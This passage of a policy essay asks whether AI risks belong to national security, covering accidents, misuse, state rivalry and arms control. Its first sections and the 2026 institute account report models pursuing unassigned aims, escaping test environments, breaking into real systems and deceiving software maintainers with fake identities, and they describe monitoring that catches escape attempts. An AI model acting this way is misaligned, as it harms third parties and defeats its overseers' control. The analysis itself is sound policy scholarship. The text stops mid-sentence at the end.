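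AI systems that pursue aims nobody assigned them would be even harder to classify. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or influencing a test. Unlike pollution, such a system would adapt as an enemy state does, but it would have no territory or population, and perhaps nothing else that a government could threaten. Deterrence, which is central to national defence, might therefore not work on it.

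The methods that do seem suitable come from security work, but civilians can carry them out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes an automatic check that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Banks use similar methods to protect themselves against dishonest employees, including locked systems, separate permissions and regular audits.

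This civilian approach depends on whether the developer can watch the system and switch it off. If a model copied itself to computers in several countries and kept running, finding those computers might require police and intelligence agencies, and perhaps help from a rival government. That would be much closer to a national security problem. None of the incidents Anthropic described went that far.

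The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* gives a reason to expect that most of them never will. The essay rejects the usual idea of "superintelligence" as incoherent and argues that people and organisations will keep most of the control, while more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. On that view, misalignment is another engineering and management problem, and Deudney's case applies almost completely to accidents. The 2026 incidents do not settle the question. The companies regained control each time, but Anthropic's own tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

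### Misuse and the November warning in Britain

Misuse, unlike pollution, involves someone who wants to cause the harm or profit from it. Police can arrest such people, and intelligence agencies can find out what they are planning. Misuse therefore belongs with violence under Deudney's criterion of intention. But "misuse" also covers a student's fake photograph of a teacher. If every unethical use of AI counted as a national security threat, that term would lose its usefulness in the way Deudney described. Organised attacks that could kill people or stop a country from functioning fit the logic of national security best.

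Even some of those risks call for ordinary defences. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a post about attackers who use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen many more such attacks since September. The attackers were using software written for people to test their own defences, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The software worked faster than a human attacker, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run.

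The NCSC also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Good practice includes closing a forgotten connection to the internet or cancelling an old access key. An intelligence agency can warn hospitals, councils and small businesses, but each has to do this work itself.

This closely resembles Deudney's account of environmental protection, and the neglect has a similar history. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, years of buying "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed. The people who saved money on security did not intend to help criminals, just as people who saved money on filters did not intend to poison a river.

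The comparison with sewage fails when attackers respond to the defence. A well-built sewage works will still cope next year, but a company that fixes all its weaknesses this year will need to look for new ones next year. The NCSC noted that current attack software is "noisy" and therefore fairly easy to detect, but warned that later versions might be quieter. The NCSC therefore has to both reduce weaknesses, which is risk logic, and study the attackers, which is threat logic.

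Its chief executive, Richard Horne, has leaned towards the second. In a lecture at RUSI, a British defence think tank, he argued against treating cyber security simply as a risk to manage. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports his evidence that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three-quarters had links to states. Those links are a good reason to involve diplomats and intelligence officers, but the figure does not show that most attacks on British organisations come from states, because it covers only critical infrastructure incidents that the agency handled.

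A week after the November post, the NCSC published another. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC's advice to organisations was still mostly routine, namely to expose less of their equipment to the internet and fix flaws within hours. Routine measures may no longer be enough as attackers get better tools, particularly if AI finds weaknesses faster than people can repair them. The November finding that good practice stops nearly all attacks was based on that autumn's attacks and could go out of date quickly.

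The case for involving security agencies is stronger where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. The International AI Safety Report includes biological and chemical risks under malicious use. A country can survive many frauds but may not be able to tolerate one engineered epidemic, so it makes sense to look for the few people who might attempt one. Keeping some information secret is also easier to justify here. But vaccines, hospital capacity and early detection of disease, which would limit the damage, are public health work.

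The NCSC's handling of the November attacks also complicates Deudney's contrast between secretive security organisations and open civilian ones. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, yet it published its findings, named six attack tools and told the public how to protect itself. Trombetta hoped environmental problems would make security organisations more open in roughly this way, though computer security had required such openness long before AI agents existed.

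### Rivalry between states

Armed forces can use AI to analyse satellite images, guide drones, break into networks and plan operations. This makes it more like oil than like pollution or soil erosion, which do not make a country stronger. A rival's lead in AI can therefore be a national security threat in the traditional sense.

AI also differs from the environment in its political geography. Deudney wrote that existing groups of opponents in world politics did not match the causes of environmental decline. The match is much closer for AI, because the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China, which are already military rivals. This applies only to competition between states. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American, and they also compete with each other.

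Security agencies would be involved in this competition whatever words people used, because armies adopt useful technologies whether or not anyone calls them security issues. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019, Congress had already created a National Security Commission on AI, and the Pentagon had asked an advisory body to draft ethical principles for its own use of the technology. The national security label probably matters most for accidents, which fit Deudney's criteria worst, because a government could plausibly put either a civilian regulator or an intelligence agency in charge of dealing with them.

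Rivalry between states only partly meets Deudney's criterion of intention. States seek military advantage on purpose, but the danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe does not require anyone to want a war. Their example is nuclear deterrence, which works only if each country could still retaliate after being attacked. AI might help one country find and destroy another's missiles and submarines. The second country, fearing that it could lose its weapons in a surprise attack, would have a reason to use them first in a crisis, even if both countries wanted only to defend themselves.

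This example doesn't require anyone to put AI in charge of a weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were cautious about how plausible it was, and they thought AI might have a similar effect in computer networks if it helped attackers more than defenders. When attackers have the advantage, a country that expects to lose is tempted to break into its rival's systems early.

This matters for Deudney's third claim because his confidence that wars had become unlikely rested on how much an aggressor stood to lose. Environmental decline did not change that. AI could reduce an attacker's likely losses by weakening deterrence, or by letting the attacker risk machines instead of soldiers. It could also increase them, for example by helping defenders track an invading army. There is too little evidence to say which effect will be larger, but a technology that can change how much an attacker stands to lose is plainly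 a matter for national security.

### Economic and military power

Deudney also doubted that shifts in wealth would lead to war, because economic and military power were "not as tightly coupled as in the past". He pointed to the peaceful rise of West Germany and Japan, and to industries that had risen, fallen and moved abroad without starting wars. If the same is true of AI, one country's commercial lead need not alarm other countries.

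AI seems to tighten the connection between commercial and military strength in at least one way. Turning a car factory into a tank factory takes months and is easy to see. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them and, with little change, help an army exploit them a day later. The attack tools in the NCSC's account began as tools for defenders. A commercial lead in AI could therefore become a military lead more quickly, and with less warning, than a lead in making cars.

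Other parts of military power would follow more slowly. Deudney noted that modern offensive operations need organisational skill, specialised products and surplus wealth. A country with an excellent AI model still has to build ships and missiles, train people to use them, and persuade a cautious bureaucracy to trust the software. The advantage would probably come soonest in cyber operations and intelligence, where the work is already done on computers.

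The German and Japanese examples also show that intentions matter as well as capability. Both countries could have built much larger armed forces but chose not to, partly because the United States protected them and they had good reason not to frighten their neighbours. Britain has no obvious reason to fear a Canadian breakthrough in AI, however useful it might be to the Canadian army. So AI weakens Deudney's point about how easily wealth turns into military power. His broader point, that a change in relative power does not have to lead to war, still holds for countries that trust each other but is least reassuring for the United States and China.

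### How racing makes accidents more likely

The three risks are also hard to divide neatly between government agencies because they affect each other, with accidents the clearest example. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) argues that structural risks arise from the wider society that uses AI and also shape it.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the woman early enough for an emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers worried that frequent sudden stops would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project.

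Competition can produce this result even when everybody dislikes accidents. Suppose two companies compete for a contract worth 100 points. Each can test its system fully, which leaves a 2% chance of a serious accident if it wins, or cut testing, which raises that chance to 12%. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts testing, it finishes sooner and has an 80% chance of winning. The winner loses 100 points if it has an accident.

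A company's expected payoff is its chance of winning × (100 − chance of an accident × cost of an accident).

| Choice | This company's expected payoff | Overall chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 0.5 × (100 − 2) = 49 | 2% |
| Only this company cuts testing | 0.8 × (100 − 12) = 70.4 | 10% |
| Only this company tests fully | 0.2 × (100 − 2) = 19.6 | 10% |
| Both cut testing | 0.5 × (100 − 12) = 44 | 12% |

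Each company does better by cutting its testing, whatever the other does. When both cut testing, each gets 44 points instead of the 49 it could have had, and an accident is six times as likely. This happens without anyone misusing anything, and a more conscientious manager at one company would mostly just lose the contract.

The law can change this by making accidents more expensive for the company responsible. If the winner lost at least 349 points in an accident, neither company would gain by cutting its testing while the other tested fully. If the loss were above about 536 points, full testing would be the better choice whatever the other company did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that legislatures, agencies and courts can reduce such pressures within a country through regulation and liability. Commercial rivalry fits national security badly because none of this requires a foreign enemy or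 an army.

Customers can also punish carelessness. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, so the engineers' shortcuts did not save the project. But a company can learn this only from accidents it survives, and much of the harm falls on the public.

Rivalry between states is harder to manage because no court has authority over them. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that America would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it was losing to opponents "operating at machine speed", though he knew such weapons could fail. A defence ministry that takes over AI safety would constantly face a conflict between preventing accidents and keeping up with adversaries, because it would be responsible for both.

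States have sometimes escaped this problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. The missile treaty was entirely a matter of national security, and defence officials helped negotiate it. So enemies can cooperate under threat logic, but their cooperation depends on careful verification because each side expects the other to cheat.

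Some developers want an agreement of this kind. In its September assessment, Anthropic supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development" so that safety research could keep up. A coordinated slowdown would also restrain Anthropic's competitors in the race, but the argument fits the example above, because a company that slows down alone gives up most of its chance of winning.

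### Accidents during tests for misuse

The September incidents show another connection between misuse and accidents. The models broke into real systems during exercises that Anthropic runs before release to measure how well they can hack. To make the measurement realistic, the company had removed the safeguards that normally stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks. A test for misuse therefore caused an accident, which would have looked like an ordinary attack to the organisations affected.

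That confusion could be dangerous between rival states. Suppose a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American power company's network during a badly configured test. American officials would have to decide whether the break-in was an accident, a crime committed with a Chinese model, or preparation for war, perhaps before anyone in China had noticed it. This has not happened, but it is the most plausible way for an accident to contribute to a conflict. Prompt disclosure and a reliable way for the two governments to contact each other would help a good deal, while strict secrecy would make the confusion worse.

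Criminals and states also use the same tools. Martin reports an FBI warning that both were using Artex, the attack software that the NCSC thought was getting the most attention. A victim who recognises the software still does not know whether the attacker is a criminal or a state, and so whether the attack is a police matter or a diplomatic one.

### Secrecy and safety findings

AI developers need secrecy to prevent theft and misuse, but they also need openness to prevent accidents. This conflict was rarely as sharp for environmental problems. Publishing a forecast of soil erosion helps farmers and gives an enemy almost nothing, while publishing a detailed account of how an AI model broke into a server might help someone else break into it.

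Anthropic made this compromise in its October report. It did not name the organisations whose websites Claude had used, partly because they asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, and it left out details it would otherwise have given. Those are good reasons, but the omissions make it harder for other developers to work out whether their own systems behave the same way, and for outsiders to check that the real-world impact was minimal.

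The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a harder case. Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the public version of a safety report, although it says it discloses failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones. Claude read the missing passage, judged it important and said the company could publish it in some form.

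Even the full details of an attack do not always have to stay secret. Anthropic published the full record of its most worrying September incident so that other researchers could study it. It also let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, see the records of all four incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. A company can therefore share safety findings with people who will use them well without making them public.

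Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention a more formal arrangement, in which reviewers check AI research for possible misuse before it is published. The choice of reviewer would matter a great deal because, on Deudney's account of security organisations, an intelligence agency would tend to see the danger in publishing a finding more readily than the danger in withholding it, especially if publication might help a rival country's engineers. Withholding it could be dangerous because those engineers may be building systems with the same fault, and an accident in their country could harm people in any other.

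## Whether AI should be presented as a threat to nations or to humanity

Some writers want governments to present dangerous AI as a threat to humanity, because an AI accident in one country could harm people in others. Others worry more that a hostile country will get powerful AI first, and they want the United States to treat AI as a matter of national security. Both groups use the language of security, but they disagree about what needs protection. Much of the dispute depends on how great powers reacted to earlier dangers, above all the atomic bomb.

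### Why it is easier to securitize a rival state

The Copenhagen School had mostly studied how states and similar groups present each other as threats. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) gives two reasons for this focus. Such groups find it easy to cast one another as enemies, and it is hard to find an audience for claims about the security of one person or of the whole world. A president can warn a nation that already thinks of itself as "we" about a foreign government, but humanity as a whole has no common leader to issue such a warning and no other group of people to name as the enemy.

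Buzan and Wæver nevertheless thought that earlier work had neglected securitization on a larger scale, which they called macrosecuritization. The Cold War is the usual example. Leaders in dozens of countries described communism or capitalism as a danger to a whole way of life, and many local quarrels became part of that larger conflict. A macrosecuritization can divide the world as well as unite it, because someone who wants to protect "the free world" is thinking beyond one country but still has an enemy in mind.

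### Nathan Sears's cases

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to act on threats to all of humanity. The tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* includes the abstract of the doctoral thesis he completed shortly before he died. Sears argued that the great powers decide what happens because no world authority can act for humanity. Their leaders may agree on joint measures when they see humanity as the thing to protect, but when they put the nation first, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

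Which view wins depends, he thought, on how stable the balance of power is, on which groups at home have the government's ear, and on what leaders themselves believe about the danger. He examined three cases in detail:

- **Atomic energy, 1942–46.** In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The plan failed.
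- **Biological weapons, 1968–72.** The great powers agreed to a convention banning these weapons.
- **Artificial intelligence, from 2014.** This case had no final outcome when Sears finished.

He looked more briefly at seven others, including the ozone hole and nuclear winter, where efforts to protect humanity had some success, and biodiversity loss, where they had little.

Sears judged an effort a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warned that humanity's survival was at stake and offered a way out, but states did not do enough to reduce or remove the danger. Failure therefore leaves us in danger by definition, so the claim worth testing is that putting the nation first causes the failure. The definition also mixes up whether leaders accepted the warning with whether they dealt with the danger. For example, governments dealt with ozone depletion although, on Levy's account,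 the American public saw it mainly as a health hazard.

### Doubts about the cause

The biological weapons case fits Sears's argument poorly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) argue in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that states gave up these weapons for national security reasons and only later negotiated the convention. The United States ended its programme partly to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries. If they are right, the best example of great powers protecting humanity began as an effort to protect national security.

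The convention's success is also doubtful. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Sears's own standard for success is whether the danger fell, and signing the convention does not show that it did.

Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union may also explain the failure over atomic energy. It already existed in 1946 and could have produced both the nationalist talk and the collapse of the Baruch Plan. Sears partly allowed for this by including the balance of power among his causes. But if rivalry is the main cause, persuading people to talk about a threat to humanity will not achieve much while the rivalry lasts.

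Researchers disagree on which cases succeeded. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) concludes that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has worked, and that existing studies struggle to explain why. The AI case is also incomplete, because Sears died two months before hundreds of AI experts signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That statement was probably the best-known attempt to present AI as a threat to humanity.

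*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but gives more weight to timing. According to a summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people in 1945 disagreed about whether the bomb endangered humanity. President Truman was half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armies and alliances depended on the bomb, and getting rid of it had become very difficult.

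Nuclear weapons may also look like a reasonable gamble to each generation. Suppose they prevent large conventional wars but carry a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4% and can easily leave the problem to a successor. Over fifty years the risk is 39%, and over a century it is 63%. AI could create the same temptation if each more capable system earned its developer a lot of money and added only a little danger.

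### Aschenbrenner and the American lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an AI investment firm, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay. He expected AI to be able to do AI research within a few years, and to become "superintelligent", meaning far more capable than people, soon afterwards. He thought a country with such a system could defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. He feared above all that China would steal the technology at the last moment. He concluded that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

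He expected the government to take charge through something like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Unlike many people who want to win a race, he also argued that a large lead would help with safety. A country one or two years ahead could stop for six months to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, but a country only a month or two ahead could not. He also suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win.

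Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse), replied the next month, relying heavily on Sears. In Futerman's view, Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed only to describe. If American and Chinese officials believe a race is inevitable, each side has a reason to start racing. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and only six of "humanity". The difference reflects the essay's emphasis, though one would expect something similar in any essay on American policy.

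Futerman's better argument is that governments that fear for the nation's survival seldom notice that they are ahead, or act as if they were. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was actually ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that Germany had no bomb. An American AI project might likewise gain a two-year lead over China and never feel able to spend six months of it on safety.

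Futerman also saw a danger in the claim that superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons. If China's leaders believed this, they would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it finished. He thought the same fear might persuade both countries to agree not to build superintelligence, especially since neither could be sure of winning.

Futerman probably gave Aschenbrenner too much credit for the race with China. The National Security Commission on AI was already writing about competition with China in 2019, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count 696 references to China in its report. Futerman also suggested that superintelligence would cost so much that only a frightened government would pay for it, but private investors have been more willing to pay than he implied. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races,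 one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The companies would presumably keep competing even if everyone stopped talking about China.

A weak point in Aschenbrenner's argument is his view that researchers might solve alignment in months. If it took ten years, a two-year lead would not help much, and the winner of the race would have built something it could not control.

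### Whether a warning about humanity could work

Several readers told Futerman that the alternative was unrealistic. One did not see why he thought great powers would unite against a threat from AI. Another had been moving towards Aschenbrenner's side, because political opposition to AI safety seemed so strong and national security officials might have more influence with a Republican administration. This reader asked what other option there was if neither a pause nor a common front was likely.

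Futerman admitted he was somewhat pessimistic about a second Trump administration. But he replied that experts had influenced earlier debates, including those on nuclear winter and the ozone layer, and that governments could regulate AI without calling it a security matter at all. His reply offers alternatives to presenting AI as a national security threat, but it does not show that a warning about humanity can overcome great-power rivalry.

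The discussion since then has not been encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) stresses how much AI could increase a state's power. In *Artificial intelligence arms control*, a post about the paper, Hochberg adds that a great power will need its own advanced AI for both its economy and its armed forces. He grants that AI weapons are developing "a mind of their own" and that this is a reason to want some control over their spread. Ferguson sees little sign of an agreement on AI arms control.

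There has been one small agreement, made by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026), who describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls it "low-hanging fruit", which seems right because neither leader had much wish to hand that decision to a machine and the promise came with no inspections.

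Other people present AI as a threat to both nations and humanity. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* reports on a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power would deter the others from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage their projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He evidently regards AI as a danger to humanity and thinks threats between states could help to contain it. The plan depends on each state knowing how advanced its rivals' projects are, and on sabotage not starting a war.

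Appealing to humanity could cause problems even if it succeeded. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that the most powerful states would probably decide what "humanity" needs and could pass off their own interests as everyone's. A government that wanted to stop anyone in the world from building dangerous AI might demand the right to monitor every large computer. Hobson and Corry doubt that invoking humanity instead of the nation removes the habits of secrecy and emergency power that grew up around national security. Deudney had a similar worry about the environment, on a smaller scale.

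### Lower standards for military AI

Fear for humanity can also be a reason to hurry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using talk of an arms race and existential risk to justify lower safety standards for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They object to the idea that because AI is so powerful, the United States must adopt it faster than China, even if this means testing it less carefully.

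They compare this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop methods for deciding how much risk from a technology is acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people and a design target of one for every 100 million. (Khlaaf and Myers West also give the target as 0.1 deaths per million, which is ten times higher and appears to be a mistake.) In a country of 330 million people, all equally exposed, the limit would allow 33,000 deaths a year and the target about three.

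Engineers can test a design against numbers like these. Nobody has agreed on such numbers for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have used their own, looser ideas of safety instead. They think AI developers have borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case", which means a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, without the strict methods behind them. Starr believed that in a democracy experts should estimate the risks and let others decide which ones the public will accept.

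The comparison shows that a country in an arms race can still set strict safety standards. But Starr's figures were for power stations, and American nuclear weapons had a worse record, with bombs lost or burned in several aircraft accidents.

Khlaaf and Myers West are more convincing when they argue that AI lacks standards than when they argue that standards have declined. To show a decline, they would need to compare the tests that armed forces required before and after adopting these models. They also group people who fear extinction and want a pause with people who want the Pentagon to buy AI more quickly. Their doubts about whether AI works well enough for military use are less justified now, at least for hacking, although a very capable system can still be too unreliable to choose targets.

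### How 25 American texts describe AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the language that influential Americans use about AI. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*, and labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary". Most of the codes came from securitization theory, and they added others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

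The researchers found both threat logic and risk logic in the government texts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk, with "regulation" making up 20.3% of its codes and "militarization" 1.6%. In the report of the National Security Commission on AI, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%. Most of the technical organisations wrote about a danger to humanity, but Aschenbrenner's essay, which the researchers also included, was an exception.

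The table uses their published counts to show roughly what share of the passages with each code in the top row also had the code in the left column.

| Also coded as | "Risk" | "Threat" | "Adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 5.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Militarization | 2.4% | 2.9% | 7.1% |

Writers who mentioned risk were about three times as likely to mention regulation as writers who mentioned a threat. But "militarization" was almost as common alongside "risk" as alongside "threat", and much more common near "adversary". Naming an enemy seems to matter more than using the word "threat", as Deudney would have expected.

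These figures come from 25 American texts that the researchers picked, and a few long reports could account for many of the passages. The researchers do not report whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. Some of the differences reflect a text's subject rather than its writer's attitude. For example, "militarization" made up 43.7% of the codes in a Congressional Research Service report about AI and national security. The study cannot show whether audiences accepted what they read, so it found what the Copenhagen School calls securitizing moves, not securitizations.

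Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not think that putting the nation first always harms humanity. A government that fears a biological attack may require AI developers to limit what their models reveal about dangerous biology, which protects other countries too. A government that wants to stop China from copying American models may make companies guard those models better, which also keeps terrorists from getting them. But a government that mainly wants to beat a rival may spend more on the race, take less care and, in the worst case, attack the rival's data centres.

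For most purposes they prefer ordinary regulation. The 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and drug companies and aircraft makers have long had to meet similar requirements without anyone declaring an emergency. They concede that a government would probably need the language of security to go much further, for example to register and control every AI system above a certain level of capability. They also recognise that managing risk indefinitely can leave people permanently uneasy.

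### Deudney on nuclear weapons

Deudney's work on nuclear weapons suggests another possibility. *Bounding Power* (2007) argues that people are unsafe both when nobody restrains violence and when a single ruler controls all of it. It argues that they need an arrangement whose members restrain one another, as the American states did when they formed a union. Deudney called this "negarchy" to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy, according to Inoguchi's review (2008). The arrangement has to cover a larger area as weapons reach further, and it had to cover the whole planet once missiles could cross the world in less than an hour.

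*Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) describes what such an arrangement might contain, though the chapter mainly summarises this school of thought and does not try to prove it right. States would inventory all the material needed for bombs and stop producing more. They would dismantle their weapons but keep the means to rebuild them at guarded sites that other countries could monitor, so that nobody could launch a nuclear attack within a few minutes of deciding to. Laboratories would be open to foreign scientists, an idea that goes back to the physicist Niels Bohr, and more than one authority would have to approve any use of a bomb.

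Deudney has used the phrase "whole earth security" since 1983, when the Worldwatch Institute published his short book of that name. The institute had published Lester Brown's paper on the environment and national security six years earlier. Deudney was writing about the planet's security well before he objected to environmentalists borrowing the word "security". The two positions are consistent because nuclear war, unlike soil erosion, is organised violence. His concern with security from nuclear violence led him to want limits on what states can do in the name of security.

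The chapter also gives an example that Trombetta could have used. During the Cold War, the American military paid for research on the atmosphere and oceans, partly to learn how to fight in new places. Scientists used this research to work out that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. A country could therefore destroy itself by launching a large nuclear attack, even if the enemy never fired back. Environmental science thus changed what security required, though it did not persuade governments to give up their weapons.

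Deudney appears to have written nothing devoted to AI. His ideas have reached the debate through Sears, who borrowed Deudney's theory that new means of destruction can make old ways of protecting people useless.

### Limits that rivals might accept

A nuclear attack that ruins the attacker resembles an AI race in which the winner loses control of what it has built. A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose two equally advanced countries can each build a superintelligent system or hold back. Getting it alone is worth 100 points, being left behind costs 100, and if the system escapes control both countries lose 400. If q is the chance of losing control, a country that builds while its rival holds back can expect

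100(1 − q) − 400q = 100 − 500q

This is more than zero only if q is below 20%. The table gives one country's expected result on either side of that line.

| Chance of losing control | Both hold back | This country builds alone | Both build | Rival builds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 50 | −40 | −130 |
| 30% | 0 | −50 | −120 | −190 |

In both rows, the two countries do better if both hold back than if both build. At 10%, however, each gains by cheating, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. At 30%, neither would want to build alone, but each would build if it expected the other to. A country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to do the same.

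The leaders in this example care only about their own countries. They need to accept only that the system would be dangerous to whoever builds it, not that humanity is the thing to protect. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. National security is supposed to ensure a nation's survival, and a policy that risks the collapse of civilisation fails to do that. Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to aim for "common security". Nobody knows the true value of q for AI, and leaders who disagree about it will disagree about which game they are playing, much as Truman and Stalin did.

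Inspections would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Bombs need uranium or plutonium, which give off detectable radiation, and Deudney notes that the world's entire supply would fit in a school gymnasium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chips that developers use to train models. Few companies can make them, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. But the same chips have countless civilian uses, anyone who steals a model can copy it, and better methods keep letting developers do more with the same equipment. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on the race between the United States and China, also stresses the limits of traditional arms control.

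Open laboratories would reassure a rival, but for AI they would sharpen the conflict between sharing safety findings and keeping methods of attack secret.

Getting started is also a problem. Inoguchi complained that *Bounding Power* does not explain how to persuade nuclear states to give up their weapons without much violence or one country taking charge. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, compares Deudney's plan with the view that only a world state could prevent nuclear war. Deudney himself thinks the prospects for nuclear arms control are now poor.

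An international agreement to control AI would have one advantage over the Baruch Plan, which failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. Nobody yet has the kind of AI that Aschenbrenner described, so no country would have to give it up. The advantage will last only until a country builds such AI.

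## What has followed from treating AI as a national security matter

Since 2025 several governments have brought their work on AI risk closer to their security agencies, so we can compare the predictions about the environment with what has happened to AI. If the predictions also apply to AI, the change should have led to more secrecy, more hostility towards foreign rivals and less cooperation according to Deudney's argument, and to more effort by security officials to prevent harm according to Trombetta's reply. The comparison is harder than it was for the environment, because the United States and China would be competing over AI even if neither treated it as a security matter.

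### New names for the safety institutes

In February 2025 the British government changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, to the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and they added a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how criminals use AI.

The rest of the institute's work changed less than one would expect from its new name. When the government set up the institute's forerunner in 2023, its advisers included the director of GCHQ, and its researchers soon began examining whether models could help people build weapons or break into computers. After the name change, the institute continued to study accidents. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Canada's AI safety institute among the partners.

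One of the institute's own tests went wrong in July 2026. Two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking exercises, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive the people who maintain real software.

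The institute was partly to blame, because it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. But it disclosed what had happened and began building better network controls and monitoring. The institute, which has "security" in its name, was investigating accidents in public, much as Trombetta would have hoped.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he told the center to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The institute had already set up a task force on national security testing in 2024.

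The clearest change was the attention to foreign competitors. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Lutnick used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The center also kept testing American models. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies agreed to let the center examine early versions of their models before release.

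In June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create a German AI Security Institute, according to LawAI (2026). Germany copied the British name but went further than Britain by having its security council, rather than a science or industry ministry, make the decision.

### The unpublished review framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Brennan Center attributes the order partly to the release of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software.

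The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review of the most capable models. It works as follows:

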